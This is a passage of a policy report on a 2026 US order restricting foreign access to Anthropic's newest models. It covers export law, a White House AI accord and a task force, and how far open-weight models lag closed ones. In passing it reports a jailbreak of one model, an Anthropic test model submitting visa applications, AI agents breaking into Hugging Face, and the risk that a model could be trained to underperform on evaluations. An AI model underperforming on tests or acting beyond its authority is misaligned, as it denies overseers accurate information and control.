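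There is also little evidence of harm. Customers lost products they were using, and defenders lost a tool that Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. But nobody has publicly traced a break-in to its absence. Doing so would be very hard, because investigators would have to show that the victim would have used Mythos 5 in those two weeks, found the flaw and repaired it before the attack. People who had GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 lost only the new model's improvements over the one they had.

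Because the restrictions were so brief, their benefits and costs were likely small. They probably had a larger effect on how companies behaved afterwards. By the end of the dispute, Anthropic had made several commitments to the government, and other developers had seen that the US government could take a product off the market in one evening.

### The confidential framework and the British testers

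The 60-day deadline in Trump's order fell on 1 August. Officials finished the testing framework that month and kept it confidential. Classifying the test of cyber abilities makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. But the order did not call for secrecy about the framework itself, such as how officials choose trusted partners or how long a review may take. Officials could have published those rules without revealing the test questions.

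The NSA reportedly wanted access to "all" models. The order had provided for early government access only to models above the threshold that developers volunteered. Wider access would help the agency notice dangerous abilities that developers had missed. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and wider access would let it see the best tools for doing so before the people who defend those computers had them.

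In September the administration reportedly asked that new models be held back from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Officials might have had a security reason for such a request, since each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. But testers in another government can catch mistakes and have less reason to favour an American company or agency. Anthropic had relied on outside testing in June, when it cited the fact that none of its testers had found a universal jailbreak as evidence that Fable 5 was safe. If the institute could test models only after release, the public would depend more on the developers and on American officials who work under unpublished rules.

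NATO and European agencies later received access to advanced American models. This is more consistent with a policy of choosing recipients than with one of keeping the technology at home. An agency that receives a finished model can use it to defend its networks but has no say over its release. A tester who sees the model before release may give the developer or the government a reason to delay it.

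### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on AI, which he calls "super intelligence". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that they promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do, staff teams to run those controls, independent outside auditors, and an independent committee to supervise the teams. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding".

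None of these four promises covers who may use a model or when officials may restrict one, so a company could keep all of them and still receive a letter like Lutnick's. The accord might make such letters less likely if outside auditors gave officials reliable information before a launch. It might equally give officials more reasons to intervene, because better monitoring reveals more problems.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Congress did not create the force, and it has no statutory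 authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It can advise the president and pressure companies, but any legal action has to come from an existing department.

The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, and its report to Trump is due 120 days later, around 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report must cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The charter also proposes considering whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round their safeguards.

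At that meeting the task force asked the president's science advisers for a separate study of AI risk. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the study would examine cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Clayton told CNBC that Sacks would lead it, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Sacks was not a neutral choice, because he had reportedly helped to persuade Trump to weaken the June order and had blamed Amodei for the alarm over Mythos.

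Michael's task was to design a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. In June, officials had learned of Fable 5's jailbreak from Amazon's report, and Anthropic complained that officials would not show it written evidence. A regular channel could let a developer explain a finding before the government drafts an order. But developers may hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if they think officials will take the model off the market, especially after Michael warned that the government would probably use export controls again.

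The force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first case as an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg cited. Clayton said the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. On 5 November the Justice Department set up its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says it will protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters.

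Trahan told CNN that the force lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or be a public-relations exercise. The concern about durability applies to the restrictions as well as the protections, because the president can change or abandon the force and the June framework without a vote in Congress.

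On 3 December members of the force met representatives of the six companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account. By 31 December each company would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for checking that its models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each would have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The White House announced no date for publishing the testing framework or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

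## Which laws let the United States withhold a model

Congress has never passed a law for blocking the release of an AI model, so the Trump administration used export controls, which deal mainly with goods and know-how that leave the country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based his order of 12 June 2026 on them. Export controls plainly cover some ways of sharing a model, but it is much less clear that they cover a customer typing a question into a website.

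### The two provisions behind the June order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, the American rules on dual-use technology. Exporters normally check a published list to see whether they need a licence. The Bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence for particular exports as soon as it arrives. The Bureau doesn't have to publish the letter or invite comments first. According to Rozenshtein, it had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

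Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter of this kind. He cited section 744.22 of the regulations and section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

Section 744.22, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, concerns the intelligence and reconnaissance branches of foreign armed forces. It lists a few countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau can require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach these users, or help them develop, make or operate military equipment. It reviews applications with a presumption of denial, which would have applied to a French hospital asking for Fable 5.

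Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for fearing diversion, but knows of no precedent for using this provision to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide. Officials could answer that spies hide their identities, so a ban limited to customers who work for Chinese military intelligence may achieve little if Anthropic cannot tell who they are. However, the provision was written about particular users in particular countries.

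Under section 4817 of the US Code's *War and National Defense*, the Commerce secretary controls "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Several departments first identify these technologies together, through a process that must include a public comment period. The secretary then controls them, and can do so through interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required". Lutnick used the interim control, but there is no public record that the departments had first identified frontier models as such a technology. Members of the House asked him about this in their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The department could point out that it listed AI as a candidate technology when it asked for comments in 2018, but that request was not a finding.

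Congress also stated as general policy in the 2018 Act that controls by one country are less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item, and that officials should limit such controls to specific national interests. If a Chinese model could do what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do, the June order fits this policy badly. But a court would probably treat the policy as guidance for officials, which Anthropic could not enforce.

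### Is a prompt and its reply an export?

The two main kinds of export under the regulations are sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology or source code is released when someone's inspection of an item reveals it, or when someone receives it in speech or writing.

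Suppose a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office in San Francisco copies Fable 5's weights to a new server. Rozenshtein considers weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. A company could object that weights resemble object code, which computers run but people can't easily read. The deemed-export rule covers human-readable source code but not object code.

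The Biden administration had dealt with that objection in January 2025, when its AI Diffusion Rule put the weights of the largest closed models on the control list as technology. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, Trump's officials announced that they were rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but the text was still in the Bureau's regulations in April 2026. Lutnick did not rely on the rule, and it would have done little to stop ordinary customers from using a model, because they never receive the weights.

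When a Canadian customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check some code, the weights stay on servers in the United States, so the model has not gone abroad. If she asks while visiting Boston, the government has to show that Anthropic released technology to her.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is not an export, because a customer sees only the model's replies, not its weights, source code or design. The essay relies on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which explains that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. The document also states that the regulations do not generally control services. According to Mayer Brown, the Bureau advised companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export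 if the user receives no technology or source code.

The government's best reply is probably that hosted access can pass on some of what makes a model valuable through distillation, in which someone asks a model a vast number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of copying its models' abilities this way. The Harvard essay responds that handing object code to a foreigner in America is not a deemed export, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. This comparison works well for the customer in Boston but less well for the one in Toronto, because sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. For the Toronto customer, the stronger argument is that Anthropic sent no copy of the model in any form.

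Officials might also cite a rule that if a program needs an export licence, so does a key that lets someone use it. Anthropic gives business customers keys for its API, but the rule fits keys that unlock a program the customer already has, and an API key doesn't come with a program to unlock.

Lutnick had a narrower option. In 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* restricted what Americans may do for foreign military intelligence, even when no controlled item is involved. Under those rules he could have forbidden Anthropic to serve Chinese or Russian military intelligence without having to claim that hosted access is an export, though the rules would not have justified cutting off Canadians.

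If hosted access counts as an export, many other businesses face legal risk. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to check whether their automated tools forward foreign employees' requests to a restricted model, which might break the law. Mayer Brown thinks the same reasoning could apply to cloud services that look for security flaws.

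The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's replies meet this definition. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the reply itself would reveal the technology, whether or not the model's weights are controlled.

This theory is persuasive for replies that exist, but the order covered replies that nobody had yet asked for. The Harvard essay calls those replies potential access at most, and notes that Lutnick named the models but no controlled item that they would help someone build. Existing controls on hacking technology also exempt information that people share to report a flaw or respond to an attack, so much defensive work would need no licence. The theory is therefore a better argument for requiring filters than for banning all foreign use. Rozenshtein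 accepts that a ban might be justified as a precaution if the filters do not work, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they did.

The export regulations exclude published technology and software, meaning unclassified material that is available to the public without limits on passing it on. This exclusion can cover open-weight models, even though anyone abroad who downloads one gets the whole model. When someone complained during the 2016 revision that posting material online was a loophole, the Bureau confirmed that posted material falls outside the rules. The law is therefore weakest against open releases, which are also the hardest to reverse.

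The Bureau could change this rule, as it already controls some published encryption software. A model whose licence restricts redistribution may not qualify as published anyway. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might also use the exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5. That argument seems weak, since Anthropic offered the model as a service without publishing the software.

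Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both doubted that remote use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he was writing before the letter became public. The Harvard essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". On the arguments so far, Lutnick had a good case for controlling who handled the weights but a weak one for cutting off customers.

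### A customer's lawsuit and a bill in Congress

Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the government over the June order on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access. Anthropic itself did not challenge the order in court. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that Legion asked a judge in Washington to set the order aside. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under export and emergency law, and that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg that the government might otherwise do the same to OpenAI.

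Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, and there has been no public report of a ruling. The government could argue that the case is moot, with nothing left for a court to decide. It made that argument in *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (2023), in the US District Court for the Western District of Texas, after the State Department had stopped regulating exports of computer files for 3D-printed guns. Legion could reply that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the No Fly List even though officials had removed him from it, because they had not shown that they would never put him back.

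Legion has a harder problem because Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency. A company can still claim that an official violated the Constitution or acted entirely outside his powers, but courts seldom uphold the second claim.

Congress may itself decide whether export controls cover remote use. On 12 January 2026, five months before the order, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025). The bill would extend export controls to foreign persons who use American items through a network connection. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the Bureau lacked this power. The inference is fair but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers an agency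 already has, and the Senate had still not voted in June.

The Senate's version is narrower. PRIA's *Remote Access Security Act* summarises the bill as covering foreigners who rent cloud infrastructure to use items on the Commerce Control List. Chinese companies can rent advanced American chips this way. Fable 5 is a finished service, and Lutnick's letter cited no entry for it on the list, so even this bill might not authorise a similar order.

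The Bureau could also use 0Y521, a temporary category of the control list for technology it has not yet classified, as it did in 2020 for AI software that analyses satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests publishing technical thresholds for frontier models in this category, so that developers would know in advance which models worried the government. A court would still have to decide whether using a listed model over the internet is an export.

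### Powers outside export law

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other business and allocate materials, services and facilities. A president could withhold a model indirectly by claiming most of the computing power that runs it. But to control a material's general distribution in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without real hardship to civilian buyers. The chips that run a model might qualify as scarce, but the model itself is harder to describe that way because the Pentagon can use a copy without taking one from anybody else.

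Companies may also refuse a priority order for something they do not supply. When Hegseth threatened to use the Act in February, Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a version of Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous killing. The Pentagon would have called that version the same product on different terms, but Hegseth never tested the point. President Biden used the Act's information-gathering powers in an October 2023 order that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

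The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the main sanctions statute, gives a president broad power over dealings with foreigners once he declares an emergency about a threat from abroad. It applies to services more easily than export law does, and the Treasury has used it to stop Americans from providing some cloud services to Russia. Since January 2025 it has also been the legal basis for limits on American investment in Chinese AI companies. No president is publicly known to have used it to withhold a model.

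The Act has an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added so that sanctions would not block books, films and news. In 2020 judges relied on it when they stopped Trump from banning the video app TikTok. A model's replies are information too, but the Treasury has traditionally limited the exception to material that exists before the transaction, and a model writes its reply only after the customer asks. Section 4817 forbids the Commerce secretary to control technology that the same exception protects, so the Harvard essay is only partly right to treat the exception as a limit that export law lacks. Legion could therefore use the exception against one of Lutnick's two grounds, though not against section 744.22.

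A US president can classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it on the government's behalf. That includes research under a defence contract and a version of a model trained on secret data, but not a general model that a company built with its own money, even if the Pentagon buys access to it. The exception is nuclear weapons information, which is secret whoever produces it. No administration is publicly known to have classified a commercial frontier model.

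A secrecy order on a patent application would cover an invention such as a training method, not the finished model, and a developer can avoid the risk by not applying for a patent. The public cannot tell whether any current order concerns AI.

A president might want to take over a developer outright. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents such a power five years earlier. Justice Robert Jackson's opinion, which has since become the usual guide, said a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an act, uncertain when Congress was silent and weakest when Congress had opposed the act.

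No president has seized an AI developer, and an executive order to seize OpenAI or Anthropic would face the same objection. Spencer Ackerman's proposal to seize AI companies under the Defense Production Act also faces a second problem, because Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property expire in 1953.

### Constitutional limits

The First Amendment is the most serious obstacle to stopping the publication of open weights. Courts have treated source code as speech since the encryption cases of the 1990s, but they have not settled whether weights, which are billions of numbers that people cannot read, get the same protection. If they do, a licence requirement for publishing them would be a prior restraint. Hosted access abroad is easier to restrict, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating overseas have no First Amendment rights. Americans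 who want to use the model could still claim a right to receive information.

Officials also may not use a lawful power to punish criticism. Judge Rita Lin struck down the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in August, writing that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate" (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Anthropic could have made a similar complaint about the June order. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth publicly celebrated the order and that the government reportedly planned no such controls on comparable models. But two weeks later officials also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which weakens the claim that they were singling out Anthropic.

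Due process generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to respond before taking their property, unless the need is urgent. In 2014 an appeals court in Washington applied this rule to a national security case. President Obama had ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a Navy site in Oregon, and the court held that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it. Anthropic complained of getting no specific details in June, so it might have had a good claim to at least the same treatment. It would have been less likely to get the order suspended while it pursued that claim. When the same court refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation, it described the damage to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain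 Risk*.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes for public use, so it would apply if officials seized a model's weights. Under a temporary ban on sales, however, the developer keeps its property, and courts rarely order compensation for lost trade. Withholding a model by regulation is therefore far cheaper for the government than buying the company, and a president has little financial reason to keep the restriction short.

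### What the European Union and China can do

Congress has not created a power to order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model, but the European Union has. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of such a model and test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk across the Union, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

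The Commission can keep a model off the European market, but the Act gives it no power to reserve one for governments. The Act does not cover military and national security uses, which remain the responsibility of the member states. Member states also issue export licences. A French government that wanted exclusive use of a French model would have to rely on French law.

Chinese officials can intervene earlier. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register if the service could influence public opinion, so in practice regulators can stop a chatbot before launch. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers services as well as goods and technology, which avoids much of the American argument about what counts as a release. It also allows temporary controls of up to two years on unlisted items. The draft rules of October 2026 would add specific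 limits on model weights.

China can reserve technology for the state more easily than the United States can. Its mobilisation law allows the government to requisition civilian property, with compensation, in a national defence emergency, and its intelligence law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese developer can in principle object, but only in courts that answer to the Communist Party.

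## How long a government could keep AI to itself

Whatever its legal powers, a government can keep an AI system to itself only until someone else steals it or builds an equivalent. Outsiders cannot measure how far ahead a secret model is, so the closest evidence is how long open-weight models take to match closed ones, whose weights stay on the developer's servers.

### How far open-weight models trail

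Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

For each day of that period, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score so far and looked for the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations.

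This rule is generous to open-weight models. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Either score could be wrong by several points, so the two may count as level. When the researchers required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. Epoch also had to leave out models with too few public test results. This could exclude the best models, which companies do not always release, and would exclude any that a government withheld.

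*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that two leading open-weight models of 2026 performed on cyber tasks like closed models 4 to 7 months older. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. On a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got only as far as a closed model from November 2025.

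AISI gives less weight to the longer test because it has few such simulations, and they have no active defenders. It also did not tune the open-weight models for maximum performance, so it may have slightly underestimated what a determined attacker could do with one.

More recent figures are at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on cyber tests in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

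All these figures show the age of the closed models that open-weight ones can match today, but not how long it will take to match today's best. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared scores on another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51, level with an OpenAI model 3.4 months older, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had already reached 60. The Decoder reported that a later joint British and American test found Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks.

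The lag has also varied widely. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first "reasoning" model, though R1 did not fully catch up.

Even the longest of these lags is short beside earlier technological leads:

| Technology | Who was ahead | For how long | How others caught up |
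| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atomic bomb | The United States | 4 years, 1945 to 1949 | The Soviet Union built its own plants, with help from spies |
| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ | 2 to 7 years | American academics discovered it independently |
| Differential cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers | IBM and the NSA | About 16 years, 1974 to 1990 | Two academics discovered it independently |
| AI, general ability | Developers of closed models | 3 to 4 months on average | Other developers released open-weight models |
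| AI, cyber ability | Developers of closed models | 4 to 7 months in 2026 | Other developers released open-weight models |

The comparison is imperfect because the AI companies were selling their models, so rivals knew what the models could do and could study their answers. Nobody outside GCHQ could study its papers, and a secret AI model would be more like those papers. But few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, whereas many well-funded companies now work on AI.

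### What a lead is worth

Suppose that the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, doubles every four months. If rivals' best model can complete 10-hour tasks, a leader four months ahead can complete 20-hour tasks. A twelve-month lead allows for three doublings, so the leader can complete 80-hour tasks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated a doubling time of about eight months for cyber tasks, using models from 2025 and earlier. At that rate, a four-month lead gives a factor of only 1.4, and a twelve-month lead gives 2.8.

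The trend also may not continue, because developers could run short of chips, electricity or useful training data, or a new method could produce a sudden jump. A secret government project would also lack the customers whose money and complaints help companies improve their products.

A twofold difference in the length of tasks that models can manage could matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the task. AISI estimates that its simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours. A model that can manage 20-hour tasks might finish the attack, while one limited to 10-hour tasks might stall before achieving the attacker's goal. Either model could do a job that takes an expert an hour.

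### Why a secret lead could last longer

Rivals without access to a model cannot use distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai (Zhipu) and Moonshot. Moonshot has said that its Kimi K3 model improved because of design changes, not distillation.

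Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation mostly slows the smaller updates between major releases. Developers build a model's basic abilities in an earlier, much larger stage of training, where computing power matters more.

The United States has an advantage in computing power and is trying to increase it. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule took effect that covers overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Z.ai had been expected to release GLM-5.5 that month, but one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its overseas computing power.

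Slower releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were as good as before. A model that trails by four months at release trails by sixteen a year later, if the leaders keep improving and nobody else releases a better one. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term. He also thinks Chinese developers will become harder to cut off as they learn to train on Chinese chips.

A follower can catch up using far less computing power than the leader used. By Epoch's estimates, Elon Musk's company xAI used more than 80 times as much computing power to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. Kimi came out less than seven months later and scored about the same. Epoch calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and public test scores may overstate Kimi's ability. Even so, the difference in computing power is so large that a monopoly on the biggest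 data centres probably would not keep others years behind.

The owner of a hidden model might extend its lead by using the model to speed up its research, as in the scenario that Apollo Research described. A project that starts four months ahead and then works twice as fast as its rivals would be sixteen months ahead after a year, because it would have done two years of work at their pace. It might gain much less if each experiment still needs scarce chips and weeks of training. Its staff would also be competing with the combined ideas of everyone outside the project.

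### How others could catch up sooner

Theft of the weights could end a lead overnight. Staff who leave can also take knowledge with them. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, used to work for OpenAI, for example. An experienced researcher can help a new employer without disclosing confidential information, because they know which approaches tend to fail. A government could forbid its staff to join foreign companies, but that might make it harder to recruit them.

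Other people may independently make the same discovery, as happened to GCHQ and happens with some secret software flaws every year. This is especially likely in AI because several companies are working on similar systems at a similar level. In Epoch's data, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released four models between early February and mid-April 2026 that scored within one point of one another. A government that withheld only one of these models would have gained very little time. To keep a lead over the public, it would have to restrict every leading developer in its own country, and the lead would then depend on how quickly foreign developers caught up.

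Withholding a government's model might also stop preventing misuse before anyone else builds one as good, because attackers need only a model that is good enough for the attack. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could exploit the delay between when a security fix for the Firefox browser is published and when users receive it. The model identified the flaw from the published fix and wrote an attack that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each.

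### China's policy on open-weight models

Chinese companies make nearly all the leading open-weight models, so how long the US government could stay ahead of the public depends partly on the Chinese government. DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with R1 in January 2025, and observers soon speculated that the Chinese government would stop such releases. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) reports that the releases continued. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that officials already had the power to limit them, and infers that they were not worried enough to use it.

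Chinese officials began to show more concern about protecting the country's AI in summer 2026. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) describes meetings at which officials discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. American models such as Mythos had added to their worries. Yet in a speech on 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source" and for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both and had not yet decided how to balance them.

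The draft export rules of 16 October were a first attempt. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that passed any one of three thresholds:

- training that used at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations
- a size of at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or amount of use

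No released Chinese model was thought to have reached the first threshold, as the largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Only four had reached the second. The third is vague enough to cover many more, because the draft does not say which ranking to use and rankings disagree.

The draft rules would not apply to weights that are already public, and The Straits Times reports that new open-source exports could receive automatic licences. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for releasing models openly abroad, according to state media quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Officials could therefore let open releases continue while gaining a way to stop them. In *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can cut off the supply.

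Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) reports that the new list was still only a proposal on 20 November. Companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies. Registration is not a licence, as Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) explains, and companies could not yet rely on the promised automatic licences.

Some developers became more cautious anyway. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights. The proposed ban may not explain Alibaba's choice, because the company had also kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for commercial reasons.

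If Beijing did stop open releases, the American government's lead would grow over ordinary users but not over the Chinese government. People elsewhere could keep the weights they had already downloaded, but they would depend on hosted access for newer models. The draft does not restrict hosted access, but a Chinese company could switch it off as easily as Anthropic did.

### Whether users switched after June 2026

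The American restrictions of June gave customers a reason to prefer models that nobody could withdraw. It is unclear how many acted on it, because no public figures appear to compare the use of open-weight models before and after. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the two months to 21 August a "breakout period" for open-source AI. It said that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do much of the programming work that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas almost nobody had used R1 for valuable work.

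That timing could reflect a reaction to the restrictions or the arrival of better models. Price is another possible explanation, and The Business Times attributes the international surge in the use of Chinese models to it.

Both defenders and attackers use open-weight models. The model-sharing company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In October the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. The White House's testing framework reportedly does not yet cover open-weight models, so both groups could keep downloading new ones while officials reviewed American companies' closed models.

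## Proposed limits on a government's power to withhold and use AI

Even a few months' lead gives officials time to favour some users over others, or to misuse a model that nobody else has. Some proposals would limit when a government may withhold a model, and others would limit how officials use the models they hold. Limits on use matter most when a model is secret and no company can object.

### A legal process for withholding

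Two days before the order of 12 June took Anthropic's newest models offline, the company's chief executive, Amodei, called for a law that would let the government block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to aircraft, which American regulators test for safety. He wanted to limit the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the order, Rozenshtein argued that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

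Such a law would begin with a published standard for how dangerous a model must be to justify withholding it. Five Democratic senators pressed for one in a letter of 3 August (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026). They asked how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a flaw the developer can repair, and an ability that creates unacceptable risk. Twenty-eight groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, urged Trump in September to publish the framework for reviewing models. The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress to the free-market R Street Institute. They accepted that parts of the framework might have to stay secret, but not the standards or the structure of the process. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, companies do not have to say whether they took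 part in a review.

A law could state the threshold, such as an AI completing an attack on a company network without human help, and leave the test questions classified to address the usual objection that publishing a standard helps people evade it.

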